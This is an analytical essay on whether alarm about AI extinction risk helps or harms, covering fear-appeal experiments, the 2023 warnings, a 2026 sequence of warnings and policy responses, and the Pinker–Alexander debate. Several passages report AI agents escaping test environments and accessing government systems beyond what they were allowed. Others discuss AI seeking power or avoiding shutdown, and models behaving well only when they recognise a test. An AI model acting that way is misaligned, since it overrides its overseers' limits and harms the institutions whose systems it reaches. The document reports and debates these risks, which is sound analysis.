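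The gloomy text increased people's willingness to share the post by 12.1 percent, more than any other intervention. But people who read it did less of the tree-planting task than the control group. None of the 11 interventions got people to do more of the task, and several others also reduced how much they did, so gloom was not the only cause. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, but by only 2.6 percent.

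These results suggest that frightening claims about AI will spread quickly but will not by themselves make people work for a solution. A person who fears a disease can get vaccinated, but one letter to a legislator will hardly reduce the danger from superintelligence, and a campaign for a treaty takes years of repeated effort. Warnings should therefore work better when they include a specific request. The results apply only loosely here, because the experiments tested ordinary people, while a few dozen officials and executives make most decisions about AI.

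### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of alarm often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Each participant in the three main treatment groups read five news items on one topic: catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

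Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently change their concern about present harms. People in every group thought these harms were much more likely than catastrophe.

In the first experiment, news of catastrophe slightly increased concern about present harms. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such reduction. Together, the experiments are good evidence that news of catastrophe does not greatly distract people from present harms, at least in the minutes after they read it.

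They cannot show whether politicians get distracted. Passing two laws at once is harder for a parliament than worrying about two dangers at once is for a person. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and wrote that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

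### What followed the warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

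Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement asked for no particular measure, which made it easy to sign. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, notes that the question of extinction soon came up at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament.

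Eight days after the statement, Britain announced the summit it held at Bletchley that November. In July, the Biden administration obtained its first voluntary promises from companies. In October, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about the largest training runs and share their test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

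The warnings were probably one cause of these measures. Another was ChatGPT, which had appeared in November 2022 and shown millions of people what AI could do. The EU had also proposed its AI Act in 2021, well before either text. But the Bletchley summit concentrated on frontier models and loss of control, whereas a summit prompted by ChatGPT alone might have concentrated on jobs or misinformation. As after Chernobyl, governments took the least demanding measures and ignored the request for a halt. The British institute that grew out of that period still tests models, while the executive order lasted 15 months, which fits Downs's remark about what survives an alarm.

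### The autumn of 2026

The warnings of September 2026 followed accidents that summer. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

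Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse them of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

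Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him within a day. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, an estimate that was persuasive largely because of his job.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type of event |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that models broke into outside systems | Incident |
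| 18 August | OpenAI announces tighter safeguards | Company measure |
| 8–9 September | Coxon resigns; Hubinger gives his estimate | Warning |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Warning with a plan |
| 14 September | Trump calls the concerns a "hoax" | Dismissal |
| 21 September | 22 leaders sign the Call for Control | Request by governments |
| 23 September | Amodei, Altman and Bengio address the Security Council | Warning |
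| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary measure |
| 9 November | States and companies sign the Paris declaration | Voluntary measure |

Hubinger described a terrible threat and said there was no plan for dealing with it. Research on fear appeals suggests that this combination is the least likely to make people act. Amodei also described a threat, but he proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. In his November essay, he argued that the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

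Politicians endorsed both kinds of warning. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. At the Security Council two weeks later, Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News. Miliband sided with the companies' leaders there. The White House accord followed within a week, and the Paris declaration six weeks after that.

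### The officials who dismissed the warnings

Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the concerns about AI a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Department of War also dismissed them, according to Franzen. In early October, after the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite making progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

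Vice President Vance criticised the people giving the warnings, telling AI companies not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask the government to regulate it (Times of Oman, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). Sceptics have long suspected that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and he is harder to suspect than an executive because he was leaving the industry. The suspicion is also weak evidence about whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

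Trump presided over the accord 15 days after he had called the concerns a hoax, though his position had changed less than this suggests. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord let the administration respond to public worry without a new law or agency. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated it as a success that showed companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

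### What the public fears and supports

Americans were already worried about AI by the time the warnings peaked. Franzen cites a survey of about 2,300 responses by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, dated 9 September. In it, 64 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to endanger human survival one day, and 80 percent expected many people to lose their jobs in the next five to ten years. A Bloomberg journalist said the data showed a year's worth of change in attitudes in one week.

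The date makes it hard to credit the change to the most famous warnings, because Coxon had resigned only the day before and Amodei had not yet published his essay. If the date is when people answered, the summer's incidents may explain more of the change than either man's warning does. Blue Rose works mainly for Democrats, and in March the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, had accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

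People can think extinction is likely and still worry more about losing their jobs. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe even after reading about catastrophe. A campaign that focuses only on extinction may therefore fail to address most voters' strongest concern.

Ordinary safety rules have the broadest public support. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, surveyed Americans in the spring of 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Drastic measures also had majority support in an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such measures. Sixty-four percent wanted nobody to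 build AI that surpasses humans, either ever or until scientists had shown it to be safe.

Both surveys predate the events of 2026, so they show that support for rules did not depend on that autumn's alarm. They are weaker evidence of what people would accept in practice, because respondents did not have to choose between safety rules and lower taxes, or say whether they would vote against a politician they otherwise liked. Legislators can safely ignore an opinion held by 80 percent of people if it changes almost nobody's vote.

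### Warnings or incidents?

Real accidents might explain the measures of autumn 2026 even if warnings had no effect. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Some of those failures affected the American government directly. Nextgov reported in the same month that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

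The accord's contents fit this explanation. The accord calls on companies to keep their models from hacking into other systems, which had just happened, but leaves out the slowdown that Amodei had asked for and the pause that Sanders wanted. Amodei gave the attack involving Hugging Face as one of his two main reasons for writing his warning. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

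Earlier warnings also had less effect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. Trump's order on voluntary testing came five months later, and nothing as broad as the accord followed until after the summer's incidents. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before its models began hacking outside systems.

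But incidents alone do not explain the timing. The companies disclosed the first break-ins during the summer, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August. The Call for Control, the Security Council meeting and the accord all came in the three weeks after Coxon resigned. New disclosures in September make it impossible to fully separate the effect of the resignation from that of the incidents, and the approaching midterm elections gave American politicians another reason to act. The measures of 2023 are further evidence that warnings can matter, since no comparable accident had happened by then.

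Whether an incident changes policy also depends on someone explaining why it matters. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called the Hugging Face attack "interesting" but said that its consequences were very limited and that safety organisations had reported it too dramatically. Amodei treated the same attack as a preview of something much worse. Officials who had heard only Sharp's account would have had little reason to call six chief executives to the White House.

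The most likely explanation is that the accidents made the warnings believable, and the warnings turned a technical failure into a political problem. Even so, most of the resulting measures already existed in some form. Outside audits, safety frameworks and incident reports had all appeared in company practice, codes or state laws before September, so officials could adopt them within weeks. Nobody had a limit on the speed of AI development that was as ready to adopt.

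The events of that September influenced the Paris declaration less than one might assume from its date. In June, Macron had already urged the G7 to regulate advanced AI together, before the summer's break-ins became public and three months before Coxon resigned.

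## The argument that alarm does harm, and the replies

Alarm helped produce the safety measures of autumn 2026, but it could still do more harm than good. Warnings might make people give up, discredit later warnings or enrich the companies building AI. Steven Pinker, the best-known critic of AI alarm, argued about it publicly with Scott Alexander that autumn.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

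On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called worried people paranoid and preposterous. Pinker declined six days later, writing that formal debates reward quick put-downs. He denied having attacked Alexander personally but stood by his criticism of the doom scenarios, beginning with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips turns human bodies into them.

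Pinker does not deny that AI is dangerous, and his letter's subtitle says only that doomerism "may be counterproductive". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a much longer essay from November, separates AI safety from AI doom. According to Robbins, whose account of the quarrel is a satire in the voice of Ayn Rand, Pinker's list of safeguards includes liability and payment for harm.

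Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that false alarms do damage. People have limited money, brainpower and worry, so an imaginary danger uses up some of what they need for real ones. False alarms can also lead to disaster. American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union fed the nuclear arms race, although the gap did not exist, and fears of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of 2003. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), a reply to the book, objects that the point about resources assumes what it needs to prove. Whether AI safety deserves money depends on whether the risk is serious, so the risk has to be assessed first.

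Much of the 2026 exchange is about what intelligence is. Pinker thinks the doom scenarios treat it as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He also thinks it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so an AI with a brilliant design for a pathogen would still have to test whether it worked.

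In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will pass humans. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training, so these abilities seem to rise together.

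Alexander also lists occasions when Pinker doubted that models would improve. In 2022 they argued about models that could not add one trophy to two others. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. Later models solved such problems easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the mathematics of fluids.

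Alexander's argument is stronger on this point. Progress will level off eventually, as he accepts, but nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below human ability. This doesn't settle whether a more intelligent AI would want anything harmful or could get it. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, a podcast episode with Pinker, asks whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without such a desire, because having more resources and not being switched off would usually help it pursue its goal, whatever that goal was.

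The models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 give this reply some support, since they were doing ordinary tasks in ways nobody had intended. But people noticed and stopped them. According to Robbins, Pinker takes comfort from AI's dependence on chips and electricity that humans supply. Alexander expects humans to hand over control themselves.

Pinker and Gowers also disagree about whether to put numbers on the risk. Suppose one person sees an 80 percent chance that AI will far surpass humans, a 50 percent chance that it will then have harmful goals, and a 50 percent chance that nobody will be able to stop it. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Someone who puts the same three chances at 30, 10 and 10 percent gets 0.3 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody could prove either set, which is roughly what Pinker means by "moods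 with decimal points". Yet by Gowers's arithmetic even 0.3 percent means 24 million expected deaths, so the more sceptical person also has reason to want strict safety rules.

### Claims about the danger and claims about the talk

Pinker doubts that the risk from superintelligence is large, and he also complains that talking about it in doomer terms is counterproductive. These claims need separate evidence, because a true warning can do harm and a mistaken one can do good. Shouting "fire" in a cinema that really is on fire may still cause a deadly crush, and a false alarm may lead people to repair something that needed repair anyway. Critics therefore cannot establish that warnings do harm just by showing that extinction is improbable, nor can supporters establish that the warnings are true by showing that they are harmless.

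| Claim | What it concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is improbable, or the reasoning is unsound | Size of the risk | More capable models that resist correction |
| Alarm breeds fatalism | Effects of the talk | Frightened people who organise |
| Failed predictions destroy trust | Effects of the talk | People who heed a warning after earlier false ones |
| Fear produces badly aimed rules | Effects of the talk | Rules that fix faults people have observed |
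| Alarm serves large companies | Effects of the talk, though critics often add a claim about motives | Rules that burden large companies most |
| Alarm feeds the race | Effects of the talk | Investment that would have come anyway |

A larger risk makes the side effects of warnings easier to accept if the warnings reduce the danger, but harder to excuse if they speed up the race. People who think extinction is likely therefore have the most reason to check whether their campaign is backfiring.

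### Fatalism and lost trust

A person who believes that AI will kill everyone whatever people do has no reason to vote, protest or follow a safety rule. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker cited surveys in which sizeable minorities, including many children, expected the world to end. These surveys measured pessimism but not its effect on people's actions. The climate experiment in 63 countries is better evidence because it tested that effect, and a gloomy text reduced people's effort.

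Frightened people have organised on a large scale, however. In June 1982, when fear of nuclear war was widespread, about a million people marched in New York to demand that the superpowers stop building nuclear weapons. That November, nine American states held ballots on such a freeze, and voters in eight of them approved it. The marchers demanded something simple that governments could do. MIRI's researchers also say that governments can avert the catastrophe, so their message is frightening but not fatalistic. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence comes closer to what Pinker fears.

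Fatalism may do more damage among AI developers than among the public. The researchers Coxon described believe that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and they see that as a reason to build it first.

Weather forecasting provides some good evidence for the argument about trust. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with many false warnings to those in areas with few. They estimated that a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. Residents had apparently learned to ignore the warnings. However, they had heard many warnings and could check each one within the hour. Few people have a comparable record of AI warnings.

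AI developers have given at least one warning that looks excessive in hindsight. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode as a reason to discount warnings about later, far more capable models.

Pinker's November essay uses a newer forecast, "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker points out that the forecasters called 2027 the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. But in the scenario, AI overtakes human researchers in 2027, and the killing comes in mid-2030. The forecasters also thought a later date more likely than not. The public may not remember these qualifications if 2027 passes quietly, so a dramatic title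 could reduce trust in the forecasters even if their actual forecast would not.

Alexander's forecast of a 20 percent chance is hard to test because neither outcome would refute it. An event with a 20 percent chance usually does not occur, but sometimes it does. Forecasters can also only lose trust by predicting extinction, since nobody would be left to credit them if they were right. They could limit this loss of trust by also predicting smaller events that people can check, such as when a model will first complete a certain kind of cyberattack. Pinker would presumably approve, since he told Alexander that bets should concern verifiable predictions.

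Free-market critics see AI alarm as the latest of many technology panics. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, describe a cycle in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. Rules that politicians write near the peak may therefore outlast the fear and hold back a useful technology.

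This cycle fits many cases, but anyone can find it by choosing technologies that turned out well. Early critics of asbestos and leaded petrol were right. In *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a report from the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that people had called false alarms and judged only four to be clear false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. The cases show that people sometimes call a warning false too soon, but most involved health and the environment, so they are weak evidence of how often warnings about software are right.

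### Badly aimed rules

Fear may lead governments to act against the wrong danger. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) argues that this is already happening. On 18 June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government 12 weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's health records.

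Korman argues that people who fear extinction have little to offer against such failures. If they define superintelligence as an AI that can get past any security control, ordinary security looks pointless by definition, and only alignment can help. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that people cannot contain such systems in the long run and must make them not want to do bad things. Korman sees the people who give these warnings as the danger, because they draw attention away from the controls that failed.

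He is right that the two problems require different work, and that a company should fix the holes in its test environments whatever it believes about superintelligence. But his account does not fit what many alarmed people asked for that autumn. Amodei and Bengio both wanted common incident reporting, which would apply directly to a case like Medicare's. The White House accord dealt with this kind of break-in, and MIRI's draft treaty is about counting and guarding chips. Companies that take extinction seriously also have reason to guard their models' weights, since a thief could remove every safeguard.

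In Pinker's two historical examples, the missile gap and the Iraq war, exaggerated fear of an enemy led to an arms race and an invasion. The closest parallel in the AI debate is the fear of losing to China, which leads governments to speed up AI development. Fear of the technology itself has mostly led to requests for tests, pauses and treaties. These can be badly designed, but they are less likely to start a war, except perhaps where a treaty allows its members to attack a secret data centre.

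### Resilience against restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in more detail that alarm can produce the wrong rules. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares nonproliferation and resilience as ways to protect society. Nonproliferation keeps powerful AI in few hands, for example by licensing developers or banning the release of model weights. Resilience is society's ability to absorb an attack or accident and recover, whoever has the AI.

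Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting powerful AI models can weaken resilience. If only a few companies may offer them, a single trick for getting around a model's safeguards could work on a large part of the world's software at once. Fewer independent researchers could study the models, fewer defenders could use them to find and repair flaws, and the remaining companies would gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on defences that also work against human attackers, such as more secure software and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

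A follow-up from 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. Once somebody leaks the weights or trains an equally capable model cheaply, the protection is gone. According to the essay, one reason governments neglect resilience is that improving it takes a great deal of ordinary policymaking, which the American federal government does badly, while intervening in a few AI companies is easier to justify than intervening in society at large. The essay warns that if governments don't invest in resilience, they may have to take extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective.

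In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues applied the same thinking to the dispute between AI's builders and their critics. They ask whether people take seriously both AI's power to transform society and how slowly people and organisations change. Many AI executives take only AI's power seriously, because they expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that expectation and conclude that the main way to stay safe is to slow the development of models. People at the opposite extreme treat today's professions and institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit around them.

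Kapoor and colleagues reject both views. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, and they count alignment as one defence among many, but they want resilience to be the central one. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think a plan that relies on keeping them scarce is weak. They also doubt that AI is about to improve itself explosively. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. AI has been doing much better on problems where a computer can check the answer, and nobody knows how long this difference will last.

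Narayanan and Kapoor expect drastic measures to make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, one that people can control without a scientific breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their essay, calls that view of AI deeply wrong but says their policy conclusions may still be correct. It argues that because AI is so powerful, the West must not slow down its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. People who are more alarmed about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore still support resilience.

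Resilience is most convincing against misuse, because attackers will eventually get capable models and repaired software protects people from all of those attackers. It also suits failures that come in stages, because society can learn from each stage. But secure software would not let people recover from an AI that had already taken control, so anyone who considers that likely will want restrictions as well. A restriction can reduce one danger while making another worse. When the Trump administration stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models, it shut out foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers.

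### Whether alarm serves the companies

Regulatory capture means that companies get rules that suit them, often because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Some critics believe the leading AI companies talk about extinction to get such rules. Others suspect that this talk is advertising, or an attempt to distract people from plagiarism and water use.

Alexander answers that the fear is plainly sincere. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. Most of the researchers in Grace's 2024 survey were academics without company ties, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. LeCun, the Turing Award winner who is not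 worried about the danger, runs a $3 billion AI company.

That is good evidence about motives, but a sincere warning can still help the company that gives it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that many people in these companies believe what they say, and finds it terrifying that they carry on regardless. His objection, which Alexander's evidence does not address, is that a decade of doom talk has made the frontier companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself very dangerous.

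The science writer Philip Ball makes a related argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and by presenting technical progress as almost a law of nature. Journalists then treat the people who build AI as the natural authorities on its effects on the world. Ball's main objection is to this framing, which arguments about probabilities don't address.

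Training a model does not qualify anyone to predict how governments or armies will behave, as Marcus also points out. But Hinton and Bengio have no company to promote, and a real danger would remain even if it were poorly framed. Ball's criticism is a better reason to bring other experts into the debate than to ignore those already in it.

The rules themselves are a better test of regulatory capture. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, which could have kept small competitors out. But when California came close to passing a strict law a year later, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The state laws that did pass put most of their duties on the largest developers, the opposite of what a company seeking capture would want. The White House accord is more open to suspicion because its signatories write their own standards.

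Critics of AI alarm also have financial backing. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups promoted many of the attacks on people who warned about AI that September. He grants that safety groups are well funded too, and Marcus puts their total funding at close to a billion dollars. An argument's funding is a reason to check it carefully, not proof that it is wrong.

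### Whether alarm feeds the race

Marcus writes that investors put in billions more every time somebody says AI will kill everyone. There is good evidence that alarm drew money and talent into the industry in its early years. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first large investors, through a 2010 conference run by the organisation now called MIRI. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they wanted a more careful company. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, partly by interesting so many people in it.

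Some of the most alarmed people accept this criticism. Yudkowsky has said that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. He and Marcus disagree about almost everything else, but they can agree on this because a claim about the effects of alarm can be true whatever the size of the risk.

The evidence is much weaker for later years. Investment grew enormously after ChatGPT attracted millions of users, and investors could see that a popular product might make money whether or not they believed AI could cause extinction. Google and others were doing advanced AI research before OpenAI existed, so somebody would probably have built large language models anyway, perhaps a few years later. Alarm most plausibly affected who was leading the race and how early it began. A new warning adds little to a race that is already this well funded, though warning that "we must get there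 first" may still do harm.

### The Y2K bug

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so at the start of 2000 many computers would treat the year as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and hospitals might fail. American companies and public bodies spent about $100 billion finding and fixing the fault, and very little went wrong when the day came.

Supporters of early warnings regard the response to the Y2K bug as a success, because the alarm led to funding for repairs that prevented the damage. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker treats Y2K as a techno-apocalyptic panic, though he allows that not every warning is a false alarm. His best evidence is that many countries and small businesses did almost nothing and had no serious trouble either. The Australian economist John Quiggin similarly argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary.

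The comparison is not quite fair, since the countries that did little often had fewer computers in critical places and used software that American companies had already repaired. The fault also caused real harm in Sheffield, where a hospital computer that had not been properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Most likely, the repairs prevented a good deal of harm, and people also paid for many they didn't need.

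Y2K shows that alarm can get thousands of organisations to do tedious work by a deadline, so it counts against the claim that frightening predictions make people give up. It also shows that successful prevention can damage a forecaster's reputation, because many people now remember Y2K as a hoax. It cannot show that alarm would work as well for AI. People knew what the Y2K fault was, when it would cause failures and how to repair it, and each company that fixed its own computers protected itself, but none of this is true of loss of control of AI.

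### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into them.

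The pause lasted about seven months, and scientists generally observed it. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these safeguards into detailed rules that set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned some experiments.

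Researchers then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found that the virus was far less infectious in this form. The institutes relaxed the rules in 1979 and several times afterwards. By 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by bacteria.

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and thought the scientists had frightened the public over nothing. The rules did delay some research on cancer viruses by several years, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of Harvard's experiments for months. Berg thought scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves. The US Congress considered several bills on the subject in the late 1970s and passed none, which may support him.

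The danger turned out to be much smaller than scientists had feared, so this history is not evidence that alarm prevented a disaster. It shows that a mistaken alarm can do fairly little harm if the halt is short and narrow and the rules are easy to loosen. The biologists also reversed the usual incremental approach, starting with strict rules and relaxing them as evidence came in.

AI developers would find this harder to copy. In 1974 a fairly small group of scientists did the work, most of them depended on public grants, and almost nobody was making money from it. A government could stop funding a laboratory that broke the rules. Frontier developers now have investors to satisfy and rivals abroad, and their companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

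AI regulators also lack a test as decisive as the one biologists ran on mice. The biologists feared that altered bacteria would spread a disease, so they could give the bacteria to mice and see what happened. Before relaxing a limit on AI, a regulator would want to know that a model will not turn against people once it is able to. But a model that behaves well in a laboratory may do so only because it recognises that it is being tested.

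## What caution costs and what it protects

The rules on recombinant DNA held up some useful research, and caution about AI will have drawbacks too. To comply with a rule, a company has to spend staff time and pay for tests and legal advice. If the rule also delays a useful product, customers have to wait for it. If a country abandons a technology altogether, its people lose whatever benefits it would have brought them.

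Compliance is the easiest of these costs to see and often the smallest. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites an estimate that regulatory tasks make up 1.34 percent of the average firm's labour costs. It adds that lost opportunities may cost far more over time, because growth compounds.

Gradual standards mostly add compliance costs and short delays for testing. Drastic measures cause long delays, and a permanent halt amounts to abandoning the technology. But a modest rule can also make a small company drop a product, and a frightened country may abandon a technology after an accident that a modest rule would have prevented.

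### What safety rules cost AI developers

Most cost estimates come from people with a stake in the answer. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) puts the cost of the heaviest requirements then under discussion at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of total investment in a model, for models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time, though it describes its assumptions as very conservative.

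The Biden administration proposed that frontier developers report quarterly to the Commerce Department. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups called that estimate far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Even the highest dollar estimate is less than 1 percent of the roughly $100 million that a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost in 2023.

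Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents probably costs a large developer a small fraction of what it spends on a model. Outside audits would cost more. SB 53 left out the annual audits in the vetoed SB 1047, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so Illinois's audits may provide the first real figures.

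Small companies that sell AI products the EU counts as high-risk face a different problem, the cost of compliance. In a study for the European Commission, researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, which opposed the law, warned small businesses to expect costs of up to €400,000 for one product, almost exactly the sum of CEPS's highest setup estimate and a year's maintenance.

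CEPS (2021) replied that a company pays the full amount only if it has no such system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the Commission's staff had left the cost out of their assessment because they believed most companies making AI already had one. The two sides roughly agreed on the cost but disagreed about how many companies would have to pay it.

Inconsistent or unfinished rules make compliance more expensive. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, and criticizes the different requirements a hiring tool has to meet in California, Colorado and New York City. That figure is for ordinary business software, which the frontier safety laws do not cover. The European Commission warned in 2025 that the lack of harmonised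 standards could significantly raise the cost of complying with the AI Act.

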